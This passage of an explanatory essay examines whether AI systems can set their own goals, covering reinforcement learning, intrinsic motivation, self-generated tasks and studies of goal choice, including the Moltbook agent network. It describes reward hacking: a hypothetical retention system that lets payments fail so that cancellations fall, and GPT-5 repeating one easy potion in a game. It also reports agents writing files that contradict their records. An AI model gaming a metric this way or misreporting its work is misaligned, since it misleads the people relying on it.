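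Dreyfus himself came close to separating goal-setting from having a body. Discussing the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits recognise smells, he accepted that a computer could model how past success and failure make things significant to an animal. In a note, he recommended adding reinforcement learning, a method in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward. When the rabbit finds that it can't reach a carrot, it expects less reward and tries a different approach.

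Dreyfus thought it hopeless to try to give a computer a model of a human body, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, detailed enough for the same things to matter to it as matter to us. His objection concerns the amount of detail required, and what matters to humans in particular. It does not rule out a program that learns a narrower set of concerns, such as a subscription company's, from the results of its actions.

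The fourth premise also needs revising. Developers now train models by trial and error as well as on records, and agents see the results of their actions while they work. When Claude traced the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, it could see whether each setting it tested produced a crash. Some learning algorithms also generate their own goals to practise. The systems that might take over the analyst's job can no longer fairly be described as having learned only from records.

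Defenders of the biological view can reply that consequences correct an agent only if they are consequences for that agent. An organism that is badly wrong about what matters dies, and it can't change that standard. A program pursues whatever measure its designers chose, and can score well while everything else goes wrong. Suppose the company rewards a system for reducing cancellations. An account that closes because a payment failed doesn't count as a cancellation, and the customer can no longer cancel it, so the system could score better by letting payments fail. The company might go bankrupt, and by the system's own measure there would be no consequence for the system.

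This is a serious problem, and having a body would not obviously solve it. An employee whose bonus depends on the same number has the same incentive, and doesn't die when the company loses customers. Companies usually correct the problem when somebody notices the missing revenue. A system rewarded for revenue would also be corrected when revenue fell, but it would not take into account anything revenue doesn't measure.

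### Caring on someone else's behalf

The premises also don't establish the conclusion. If nothing matters to a model, it follows only that the model can't pick out what matters to itself, whereas the analyst's job is to pick out what matters to the company. A good doctor finds the signs that matter to a patient's health even in patients he or she dislikes. Jaeger and colleagues say that something's relevance to an organism depends on how it helps or hinders the organism's goals. One agent can judge whether something helps or hinders another agent's goals.

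Haugeland's work suggests a reply. He distinguished original meaning from derivative meaning, which a thing gets from something that already has meaning. The marks on a map, for example, get their meaning from the people who use it. A defender could say that stakes work the same way, and that the doctor can take on the patient's stakes because the doctor has had things to lose, whereas a model has only been trained on text about loss.

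That may be correct as an account of understanding, but a tool can be useful without caring about anything, as a map is. For judging a job, it matters more whether systems with only borrowed stakes make more mistakes than people do about what matters to others, or different ones. Haugeland's view suggests checking whether they abandon an approach when it isn't working. The research agents described earlier did badly at this, patching weak projects instead of rethinking them. They might have done so because they didn't care about the answer, or because they had little practice at starting again.

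An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) shares Haugeland's starting point but suggests that, with enough time, people might make computers give a damn. It also draws on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who influenced Dreyfus.

### Employees have framers too

Shipper's regress ends with a person because a person gave the AI its goal. The same reasoning applies to the analyst, who may replace "why do customers cancel?" with a better question, but only to serve a goal the head of retention assigned. If working towards an assigned goal means an AI isn't a framer, then hardly anyone with a job is a framer either.

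Shipper could answer that the analyst, unlike the AI, also has goals outside the job that no employer assigned. But the analyst didn't choose all of those either. Evolution and upbringing did much to shape them, as they did the toddler's delight in balloons, so the origin of a goal can't be what makes it someone's own. A more promising difference is that nobody can replace the toddler's wants by typing a new instruction.

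Haugeland offers a stronger defence of the distinction. He argues that people can refuse the rules they are given because they can distinguish what they are told to do from what they ought to do. The analyst, for example, might discover that the company deliberately hides the cancel button and decline to help it keep customers that way. In a computer, Haugeland says, one program can block another, but the machine can't refuse whichever program has the highest priority. He calls the suggestion that a person's conscience is merely a higher-priority rule "absurd, and even vile". He mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it, but he does identify something missing from the regress to a framer, which is that employees can reject a goal as well as serve it.

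The ability to refuse instructions matters more in some jobs than in others. An auditor who can't say no to a client isn't doing the job, so a test of an AI auditor should include instructions it ought to refuse. Someone who formats invoices rarely needs to refuse anything.

### Whether anyone could test the claim

Shipper warns in his essay that any difference between people and models that is concrete enough to point at is also concrete enough for a model to improve on. In *Transcript*, an interview from the day after the essay was published, he adds that any statement of the difference will therefore be wrong. He says people have to be comfortable with abilities they can't fully articulate.

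Work on relevance gives some support to the warning, because people described part of what they do and engineers then began to build it. Jaeger and colleagues' paper builds on a theory that John Vervaeke, a co-author, published with others in 2012, about how people select what is relevant from more information than they can consider. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates that theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of material. It treats relevance as specific to a task, so it doesn't address who chooses the task.

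Using the warning to defend human uniqueness, though, makes that claim impossible to test. If nobody can state the advantage humans have, no ability that AI acquires will ever count against it, because a believer can always say that the real advantage was something else.

A removal test avoids this problem because it measures the effect of an advantage without anyone having to describe it. The company can check whether a replacement finds the failed payments without knowing how the analyst found them. The situation has to be new to the system, since otherwise the answer may already be in the finished work it learned from. If the company repeated the test each year with that year's surprises, it would learn whether people remain better than the system at noticing new problems.

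Shipper could object that people decided what to count as output, so even a perfect result would fall within a framing that people chose, but would then be predicting no difference in the work. Jaeger and colleagues face a similar choice. If they call every success by a machine mimicry, no performance could refute them, but they also give employers no reason to expect a worse report. They could instead predict that, in unfamiliar situations, programs will keep missing things that people notice in the same records. That prediction could be false, and companies already hold much of the evidence needed to check it.

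## Whether a learning system can form goals from feedback

People often form goals that nobody assigned them. Suppose a woman moves into an old house in January. Because she feels cold, she notices a curtain moving although the window is shut. She decides to seal the window and tapes around the frame. The curtain stops moving, but her feet are as cold as before, so she starts sealing the floorboards instead.

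If framing depends more on encountering consequences than on having a body, a program might be able to go through the same process. Researchers have a method for each step but mostly study the methods separately.

| Step | In the cold house | Method in a learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Feeling cold | A reward for bringing a variable closer to its target |
| Attention | Noticing the curtain | Learned estimates of what leads to reward, and rewards for curiosity |
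| Goal | Sealing the window | Goals that the system generates, each with its own measure of success |
| Action | Taping the frame | Reinforcement learning |
| Consequences | Feet still cold | Measurements from the environment |
| Revised goal | Insulating the floor | Moving to goals where success is changing, and retaining the lesson |

### Learning from a given reward

In reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It searches by trial and error for the way of choosing actions that brings the largest expected total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

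Take the program that decides when to retry rejected cards, and let its reward be the money it collects. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After every attempt, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what actually happened:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next state)

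The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If α is 0.1 and the program's estimate for retrying a card on payday is £4, collecting £10 with no further payments to come raises the estimate to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10, or £4.60.

After many attempts, the program's estimate for paydays is high, so it waits for them. It has learned that the date is relevant without anyone telling it so. But it can learn this only about features its designers let it observe. If they had left out the date, it could not have learned to wait for paydays, however much feedback it received.

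The designers also chose the amount of money collected as the reward, and the algorithm would work the same way with any other number. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for the action and some of the attention, but not for the need, which the designers supply.

### Searching for a good reward

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but animals learn from hunger, pain, pleasure and apparently curiosity, not from a count of their offspring. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes experiments in which hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and crossed an electrified grid to reach a new space. Evolution probably built in the motive to explore, whereas psychologists once thought that exploring became rewarding because it had led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, and exploring stays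 rewarding even when food never follows.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already asked what reward a designer in evolution's place should give a learning agent. The designer has a measure of success, called fitness, and a range of environments in which the agent might find itself. The optimal reward is

R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward R in one of those environments, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and chance. There are two searches, one inside the other. The agent spends its life learning to get more of R, and the designer compares whole lives to find the best R. The agent itself never has to know what fitness is.

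Rewarding fitness directly isn't always best. Singh and colleagues tested this by trying 54,000 reward functions in a simulated six-by-six grid with two boxes, where fitness was the amount of food the agent ate. Food was present only in closed boxes, and the agent had to eat it in the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life.

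The best reward function penalized hunger by 0.01 per step while a box was opening, instead of 0.05. This led the agent to play with the empty boxes. By the time food appeared, it had learned the way to both boxes, and it ran between them, eating from each. An agent rewarded only for eating mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close.

So designers can get more of what they want by rewarding something else as well. The size of the extra reward matters, because some reward functions produced agents that opened boxes even more often but didn't stop to eat. A company might reward a system for explaining unexpected changes in its records as well as for keeping customers. The system would then have a reason to investigate the "no reason given" group before anyone knew that it mattered, though it might also investigate many things that didn't matter.

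### A need as a distance from a target

In the boxes experiment, the designers simply assigned a number to hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive such numbers from the state of the body. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. They define drive, D, as the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, and reward as the reduction in drive:

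r = D(now) − D(next)

Suppose an animal's blood sugar is 2 units too low and a piece of fruit raises it by 1.5. Drive falls from 2 to 0.5, so the reward is 1.5. If the same animal eats the same fruit when its blood sugar is already ideal, drive rises from 0 to 1.5 and the reward is −1.5. The fruit's value depends on the animal's needs, which is part of what philosophers mean when they say that things matter only to a being with something at stake.

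Discounting is necessary here. Without it, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that goes straight from a drive of 2 to a drive of 0 earns 2. One that first lets its drive climb to 10, where it might well die, earns −8 and then +10, which is also 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour earns −8 + 9 = 1, so the direct route earns more. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, getting the most reward and staying closest to the ideal state require the same behaviour.

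The theory also explains some behaviour that prevents a need from arising. When experimenters gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, the resulting drop in body temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to artificial agents that learn with neural networks.

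The variables don't have to belong to a body. The subscription company could give a program targets for revenue, complaints and the number of active customers, and reward it for moving all three closer to target. The program would then lose reward if it let payments fail, even if that reduced the number of recorded cancellations. Somebody would still have to choose the variables and the targets.

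### Goals that a system sets for itself

A reward measures how well an agent is doing without specifying any particular goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys systems that generate goals and reward themselves for reaching them. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek words for self and goal. In these systems, a goal consists of a description, such as "the block is on the shelf", and a function that measures progress towards it. The agent produces both parts, or at least chooses among existing ones, and then practises reaching the goal.

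This is one form of intrinsic motivation, in which a system computes its reward from its own experience. Other forms reward the system for encountering something new or hard to predict, without giving it a goal to reach.

An autotelic agent needs a way to choose what to practise, because some goals are too easy and others are impossible. Many systems use learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success at a goal. Suppose an agent has three goals:

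| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | (1 − success) × progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 96% | 1 point | 0.0004 |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 0.10 |
| C | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 0 |

The agent practises B. The last column shows a rule from one of the surveyed systems, which also gives more weight to goals the agent hasn't yet mastered. Here, B outweighs A by 250 to 1. Many systems count a fall in success as progress too, so if success at A later dropped to 80 per cent, the agent would return to it. The agent has to try C occasionally, or it would never discover that practising B had made C possible.

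A simpler rule would choose goals of medium difficulty, but this can favor goals whose outcomes depend on chance. An agent that tries to predict coin tosses will always succeed about half the time, so the goal would count as ideal under this rule even though the agent's learning progress is close to zero.

The range of possible goals is a more serious limitation. In most of the systems that Colas and colleagues review, engineers defined that range in advance, for example as all the positions in a maze. Others take their goals from situations the agent has already encountered. One exception, IMAGINE, describes goals in language and recombines the parts, so an agent that knows how to push a ball and lift a cup can try to lift the ball. The cancellation analyst's better question could arise similarly, from "explain why customers leave" and "count the failed payments". But many other combinations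 would be useless, and learning progress only identifies the ones the agent is getting better at.

### When curiosity follows noise

Rewarding curiosity can go wrong in a way that matters for the analyst's job. An agent that earns reward whenever its predictions fail will seek out whatever it can't predict, including things nobody could predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because the standard example is a television showing random images. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that adding such a television to a simulated maze drastically slowed the agents' learning, although some eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

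*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured how much rewarding an agent for prediction errors can harm its learning. In half of a 900-cell grid, each cell always showed the same pattern. In the other half, cells showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model of an agent that moved at random had an average error of 2.35 when predicting the fixed patterns. The model of an agent rewarded for prediction errors had an average error of 7.11, because that agent spent nearly all its time among the random patterns.

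Rewarding the agent for the drop in error after each update helped, but its error of 2.94 was still worse than that of an agent moving at random, because a single observation is too noisy a measure of improvement. Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain once learning is complete, and rewards only the error above that level. This reduced the final error to 1.86. They have tested the method only in this small grid, where moving at random works fairly well.

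An agent therefore needs enough attempts to measure its learning progress reliably. In the example above, a rise from 30 to 50 per cent would be weak evidence if the agent had made only ten attempts each time, because the difference would be only two successes. The analyst has the same difficulty when more customers than usual leave without giving a reason. Some of the change from month to month is chance, and a system that investigated every unexpected change would rarely finish the report.

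### Rewards from the world

The experiments so far took place in simple worlds or laboratories. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, propose extending reinforcement learning to ordinary work. They object that developers often train language models on human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an answer before seeing what happens when someone acts on it. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert doesn't appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure effects in the environment. For a cake recipe, this would mean asking people whether the cake tasted good instead of asking an expert to rate the recipe.

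Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible measurements, including profit, exam results, error rates and energy use. A user would state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then change over time in response to the user's satisfaction. The agent would also learn in one continuous stream over months or years, so it could accept a poor result today for a better one later.

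This would leave much of the framing to the agent, which would have to work out what affects this person's fitness, but the goal of getting fitter would still come from the user. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee alignment. They also warn that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act for long periods.

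At the subscription company, the head of retention's dissatisfaction could correct a system that let payments fail. But the head of retention would first have to notice the problem, and noticing it used to be the analyst's job.

### Models that write their own exercises

Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models on tasks that the models propose themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote small programming puzzles and then solved them, for example by predicting what a program would output. A computer ran the programs to check the answers. The model received no reward for proposing a puzzle that it always or never solved. For other puzzles, the reward was 1 minus the model's success rate, so proposing a puzzle it solved once in eight attempts gave a reward of 0.875.

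Zhao and colleagues added no human-written problems, yet their system beat earlier ones trained on tens of thousands of such problems by 1.8 points on average. Practising on programs also raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for one model and 15.2 points for a version specialised in coding. Both models had learned from large amounts of text before this training, so people's work had already shaped the puzzles they could produce.

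*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) moved from single puzzles to whole environments, such as a game or a simulated database with tools for changing it. The model writes the environment as a program, together with a hint. It then attempts the environment with and without the hint, and its reward for designing the environment is higher when the hint makes a large difference, because such a task is possible but not yet mastered. After 400 rounds, a model with 30 billion parameters averaged 58.3 on eight tests it hadn't trained on, up from 50.2 before training. The best method using a fixed set of environments averaged 53.0.

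The variety of tasks depended on human-written documents. In each round, Liu and colleagues gave the model new passages from these documents to base its environments on. On a scale where 1 means that every environment is different, variety was 0.68 with the documents. Without them it was 0.04, and the model wrote almost the same environment again and again. This gives some support to Shipper's view that models depend on work people have already done, at least as a source of new tasks.

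But this limit may not be permanent. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and Li (2026) began with two untrained networks and no human text. One wrote programs that produced sequences of data, and the other learned to predict them. With more computing power, the second network got better at predicting real data, although it had never trained on any. This shows that a search over programs can produce useful variety, but it is far from showing that such a search would find tasks a company needs done.

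Most knowledge work has no answer that a computer can check. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with three models: one that sets tasks, one that answers them and one that judges the answers. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which the researchers have reason to expect one to be better. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should usually beat one written in a single attempt. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods got worse after two. It beat them by an average of 8.0 points on open-ended tasks.

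In all four systems, the goals are exercises, chosen for what the model can learn from them, and nothing else depends on whether it succeeds. The analyst has to choose questions whose answers matter to the company, even though these may teach the analyst nothing. For example, a payment fault is worth finding even if the analyst has found a dozen before. Some designers ask a language model which tasks are interesting, assuming that it has absorbed people's judgement from text. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that assumption.

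### What deployed models retain

All of this learning takes place during training. Downes (2026) notes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on a paper of the same name, that developers normally freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, after training. A deployed agent can still respond to the consequences of its actions, because the results become part of the text it is processing. It can change its approach and its intermediate goals several times in an afternoon, but its weights stay the same.

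Agents can carry some lessons forward in stored notes. An agent that finds the failed payments in March could write a note to check the payment logs when "no reason given" rises, then read the note in April and check them. This may be all the analyst's job requires, but the agent has to record the right lesson and find it again when a somewhat different problem comes up. A developer can also train the next model on records of earlier work, though that may take months and gives every customer's agent the same lessons.

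The paper that Downes discusses suggests a more direct route. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that a model with 27 billion parameters examined its own failures on math problems and found an internal pattern associated with running out of space before finishing. It weakened that pattern in its weights and became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 new problems. This is a research result, and the model had graded answers to work from. An analyst's reports usually aren't graded, and the consequences of a bad one may take six months to appear.

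As of late 2026, AI systems go through the whole process from need to revised goal during training, and a shorter version of it within a single task. Deployed models mostly lack the slow part of the human process, in which years of consequences change what a person notices.

### Whether evolution is just another designer

A sceptic can point out that although these systems generate goals, a person wrote the outermost reward in every one of them, and so decided what makes a goal worth generating. Zhao and colleagues decided that a puzzle is worth more when the model rarely solves it, and Liu and colleagues decided how much weight to give the effect of the hint.

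A system can form new goals even when its reward is given. The agent in the boxes experiment, for example, learned to open boxes that had never contained food. The usual reply to sceptics is that evolution set people's rewards too, including those behind the toddler's delight in balloons, and people form far more elaborate goals than the agent did.

The parallel is weaker as an argument that machines could have ends of their own in the way people do. A developer has a use for the system and can change its reward at any time, whereas evolution has no purpose for the toddler. Employers will generally see the developer's control as an advantage, but it keeps the system's goals tied to someone else's purposes.

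Defenders of the biological view also point out that living things die if they are badly wrong about their needs, while a program can go on pursuing a bad target. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that evolutionary theory can't fully explain what makes something an agent, and that an explanation has to begin with the physics of how life arises and maintains itself.

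It isn't clear that people have anything like a reward function. In the May 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx leaves open what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us. If nothing in a person plays that role, evolution didn't write our reward function in the sense that a programmer writes one.

For a job, the most important difference may be how long the reward lasts. The woman in the old house keeps feeling cold until she fixes the floor. A frozen model that writes the cancellation report in June receives no reward or penalty when customers leave in July. It acts on dispositions that earlier rewards produced, and July's losses can affect its work only if a person or another program tells it about them.

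## What current models do when they choose their own goals

Developers train most language models to follow instructions, but a user can still let the model choose a goal. Researchers have tested this by offering models a short list of goals, giving them no task, and placing them in simulated offices full of unfinished work. They have also studied a social network where thousands of agents seemed to be choosing their own goals.

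### A game with six goals

Molinaro and colleagues compared five models with 175 people who had played an alchemy game. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions as the goal and then picks ingredients in order. Some potions need two ingredients and others four. The player learns only whether the flask filled. There are 12 possible ordered pairs of the four ingredients and 24 possible orderings of all four, so guessing rarely works.

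Players first practised each of the six potions twice. They then chose freely which potion to make on each of 144 turns, before a surprise test on all six and on two new potions whose recipes they could infer from the others. Nobody earned extra money or course credit for learning the recipes, so players who explored did so largely out of intrinsic motivation.

The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which its developers had trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. Each played 50 games in text form, with a record of its earlier turns.

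Goal entropy measures how varied a player's choices were:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of free turns spent on potion i. Choosing the same potion every time gives 0, and choosing all six equally often gives ln 6, or about 1.79. Repetition is the share of turns on which the player chose the same potion as on the previous turn. The surprise test is necessary because a player who finds one recipe and keeps using it can succeed on nearly every turn without learning anything else.

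| | Success on free turns | Surprise test, six potions | Repetition | Goal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

People's choices had an entropy of 1.67, about what a player would get by choosing evenly among five potions. People typically learned the recipes one by one and then rehearsed them in cycles.

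GPT-5 usually found one potion it could make, nearly always an easy one, and kept making it. It succeeded more than twice as often as people did, but its median score on the surprise test was 17 per cent, the score a player would get by knowing one of the six recipes. Qwen3 did much the same. Claude also kept choosing the same potion, but without first finding a recipe for it. In all 50 games, it most often chose the first potion in the list. Centaur switched potions more often than people did and learned little. Only Gemini explored widely and learned almost everything.

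Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as reward hacking, meaning it exploited a known way to get positive feedback. But the instructions presented a game about making potions and didn't mention learning, so GPT-5 arguably followed them. People didn't know about the test either, and they explored anyway. Many were probably bored with making the same potion, and this kind of experiment can reveal motives such as boredom.

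### Trying to make the models choose like people

GPT-5 had played with its reasoning set to the minimum. When the researchers asked it to reason in up to 100 words before each choice, its success rate rose to 99 per cent, but its choice of goals became even narrower, with entropy falling to 0.04. Reasoning helped Qwen3 more, raising its goal entropy from 0.20 to 0.73 and doubling its test score to 38 per cent.

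The researchers also told three of the models to act as university students earning course credit. This barely changed how GPT-5 or Qwen3 behaved. Gemini overshot the human rate, going through all six potions in a regular cycle about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

Another version kept the same structure but used acrobatic moves instead of potions. Claude's success rate rose from 7 to 45 per cent, while its entropy stayed below 0.1. So a model can get much better at reaching its goals without changing how it chooses them.

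People had played on a screen, whereas the models had played a text version. To test whether the text format explained the models' narrow choices, the researchers had GPT-5.4 operate a copy of the website that people had used. It repeated its previous goal on 84 per cent of turns, often with a recipe that had already failed, and its entropy was 0.30. The text format therefore doesn't explain the narrow choices, although GPT-5.4 may also have had trouble reading the screen.

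A second game tested when players give up a goal. Players filled nets with crab, octopus or fish, and lost the contents of a net if they switched animals before it was full. The number of each animal on offer kept changing, so switching was sometimes the better choice. People tend to stay with their first choice too long. Gemini and Qwen3 did this about as much as people do, and GPT-5 did it more. Claude abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 games, and never switched more than once in a game. An analyst who behaved like that would keep ranking the reasons on exit forms long after the card processor changed.

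### What six potions leave out

Every player chose goals from a list written by somebody else, and the rules defined success. The cancellation analyst, by contrast, came up with a better question that wasn't on any list. The players also weren't working for anyone who needed a particular potion, so the game doesn't test whether a model would choose goals well for somebody else.

Choosing goals differently from people isn't always a fault. Gemini, for example, learned more recipes than people did. The differences matter most to designers who use a model instead of people to judge which tasks are interesting, as some builders of autotelic agents do. The models vary too much for any conclusion to cover all of them, and by late 2026 their developers had released much stronger ones.

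### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents without the list. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, each ran three times, with ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote itself a note, which it used to start the next. It could also store memories and message a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In one, OpenAI's o3 began by studying ant colonies, whose members mark good routes with scent. It proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid, worked out the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, but found four bugs by reading it.

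In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted the first thing it would do in the next cycle, got it wrong, and redesigned the experiment to predict only the type of action. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Opus produced philosophy. The settings made each model's output fairly predictable, which may have made its runs more alike. But Grok had the same temperature setting as GPT-5, and each of its three runs followed a different pattern.

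The instructions probably influenced what the agents chose. They told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration", that it existed in cycles, and that it had to choose proactively what to explore. For an agent that had just read this and had no tools except memory and messages, its own strange situation was an obvious subject. The operator also steered some runs. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the point was to see what emerged when an agent was free to investigate. An Opus agent took up finitude after the operator mentioned being mortal.

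Every model received the same instructions, though, so these can't explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus wrote philosophy. Szeider attributes the patterns mainly to training. The agents did set goals, in the sense that they chose subjects nobody had mentioned to them, such as ants in o3's case. It is much less clear whether they had ends of their own, since all they had been asked to do was keep exploring. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) similarly argues that agents that set their own tasks always do so within limits set by their software or their prompt, even when the prompt is very vague.

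### An office full of unfinished work

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger study, gave agents useful work to find in four simulated workplaces: a city dividing up a budget, a hospital planning its wards, a college preparing a course catalogue, and a local authority monitoring its waterways. Each workplace was a folder of records containing problems that an employee might deal with unasked, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. The records also determined the correct way to resolve each problem.

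Ten models worked in these folders, in runs of up to 50 turns. In 1,800 runs, the instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 97 per cent of these runs, but in 80 per cent they wrote nothing and kept going until they ran out of turns or time. Only 9 per cent ended with a file whose checkable content was all correct. When the instructions asked for a summary of the files, 86 per cent of runs produced something, though in half of them the agent hadn't read the records it was supposed to summarise.

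Agents produced something in 19 per cent of the open-ended runs, compared with 16 per cent in an earlier experiment that gave the same models an almost empty folder. The difference could be due to chance. Access to real work made the agents read more but did not make them noticeably more likely to act.

In a further 600 runs, the instruction was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," which is close to what a manager might say to the cancellation analyst. The nine models that had also been in the earlier runs named at least one of the problems in 59 per cent of their new runs, but worked on one in only 3 per cent. At the subscription company, such an agent might remark that many customers had given no reason for leaving and then go back to reading the exit forms.

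The tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had replaced an older version of Claude. It worked on a problem in 87 per cent of its runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Most of the other models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their idleness is weak evidence about the strongest agents.

The test also undercounts asking for instructions, which is a sensible response. In about a third of the open-ended runs, agents said they needed an instruction, but they had no way to ask for one, so Kozachek and Srivastava had to record these runs as inactive. A new employee who asks the manager what to do first is doing better than one who does nothing. The folders also changed only through the agent's own actions, so an agent that responds well to a new email or a missed deadline would look passive.

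### Who was choosing on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that stores an agent's personality, instructions and memory in text files and activates the agent on a schedule. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and to have declared their hostility to humanity. News coverage presented this as machines developing their own intentions.

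It wasn't clear who had written the posts. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and an investigation showed that people could post directly as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from human prompting by looking at when each account posted. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

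CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.2. One with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.4. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent were classed as autonomous and 55 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

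Li then traced six of the themes that had made headlines and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The posts about consciousness, the religion and the cryptocurrency promotion all came first from accounts that posted at irregular intervals. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" probably came from the site's instructions, which suggested that they post about something they had helped their human with.

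The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Accounts with irregular timing made up 88 per cent of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, which Li takes as a sign that people were directing them. But the paper gives inconsistent accounts of whether scheduled agents needed their owners to log them in before they could resume posting. Li also had no posts of known origin on which to test the classification.

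Irregular timing has innocent explanations, too. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) notes that an agent may wake because another agent mentioned it, or stop because its owner closed a laptop. Lewis looks for posts that no person could have typed, such as two comments of more than 700 characters that the agent eudaemon_0 posted less than a millisecond apart.

Fast posting shows that a program posted the comments, but not who chose the goal. Li found that four accounts had produced about a third of the comments collected in the site's first days, often within seconds of one another, and concluded that a person was running them with a script. Regular timing doesn't show who chose the goal either, since a person can set the schedule and specify everything the agent does.

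*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied the instructions given to agents on Moltbook. The agents regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and followed it. Using archived copies, the paper identified six changes to the instructions and compared the agents' behaviour before and after. New limits on posting took effect at once. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist. They carried out the steps but showed little sign of adopting the goal behind them, whereas people who wanted a good discussion site might have upvoted good posts without the extra step.

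Researchers can also find out what humans contributed by controlling it. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week. Changing only the file that described an agent's personality moved the average length of its posts and comments from 9 words to 261, while changing only the underlying model moved it from 92 to 216. Both changes had a large effect, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) probably goes too far in concluding that an agent's human creator determines what it believes and which topics it takes up.

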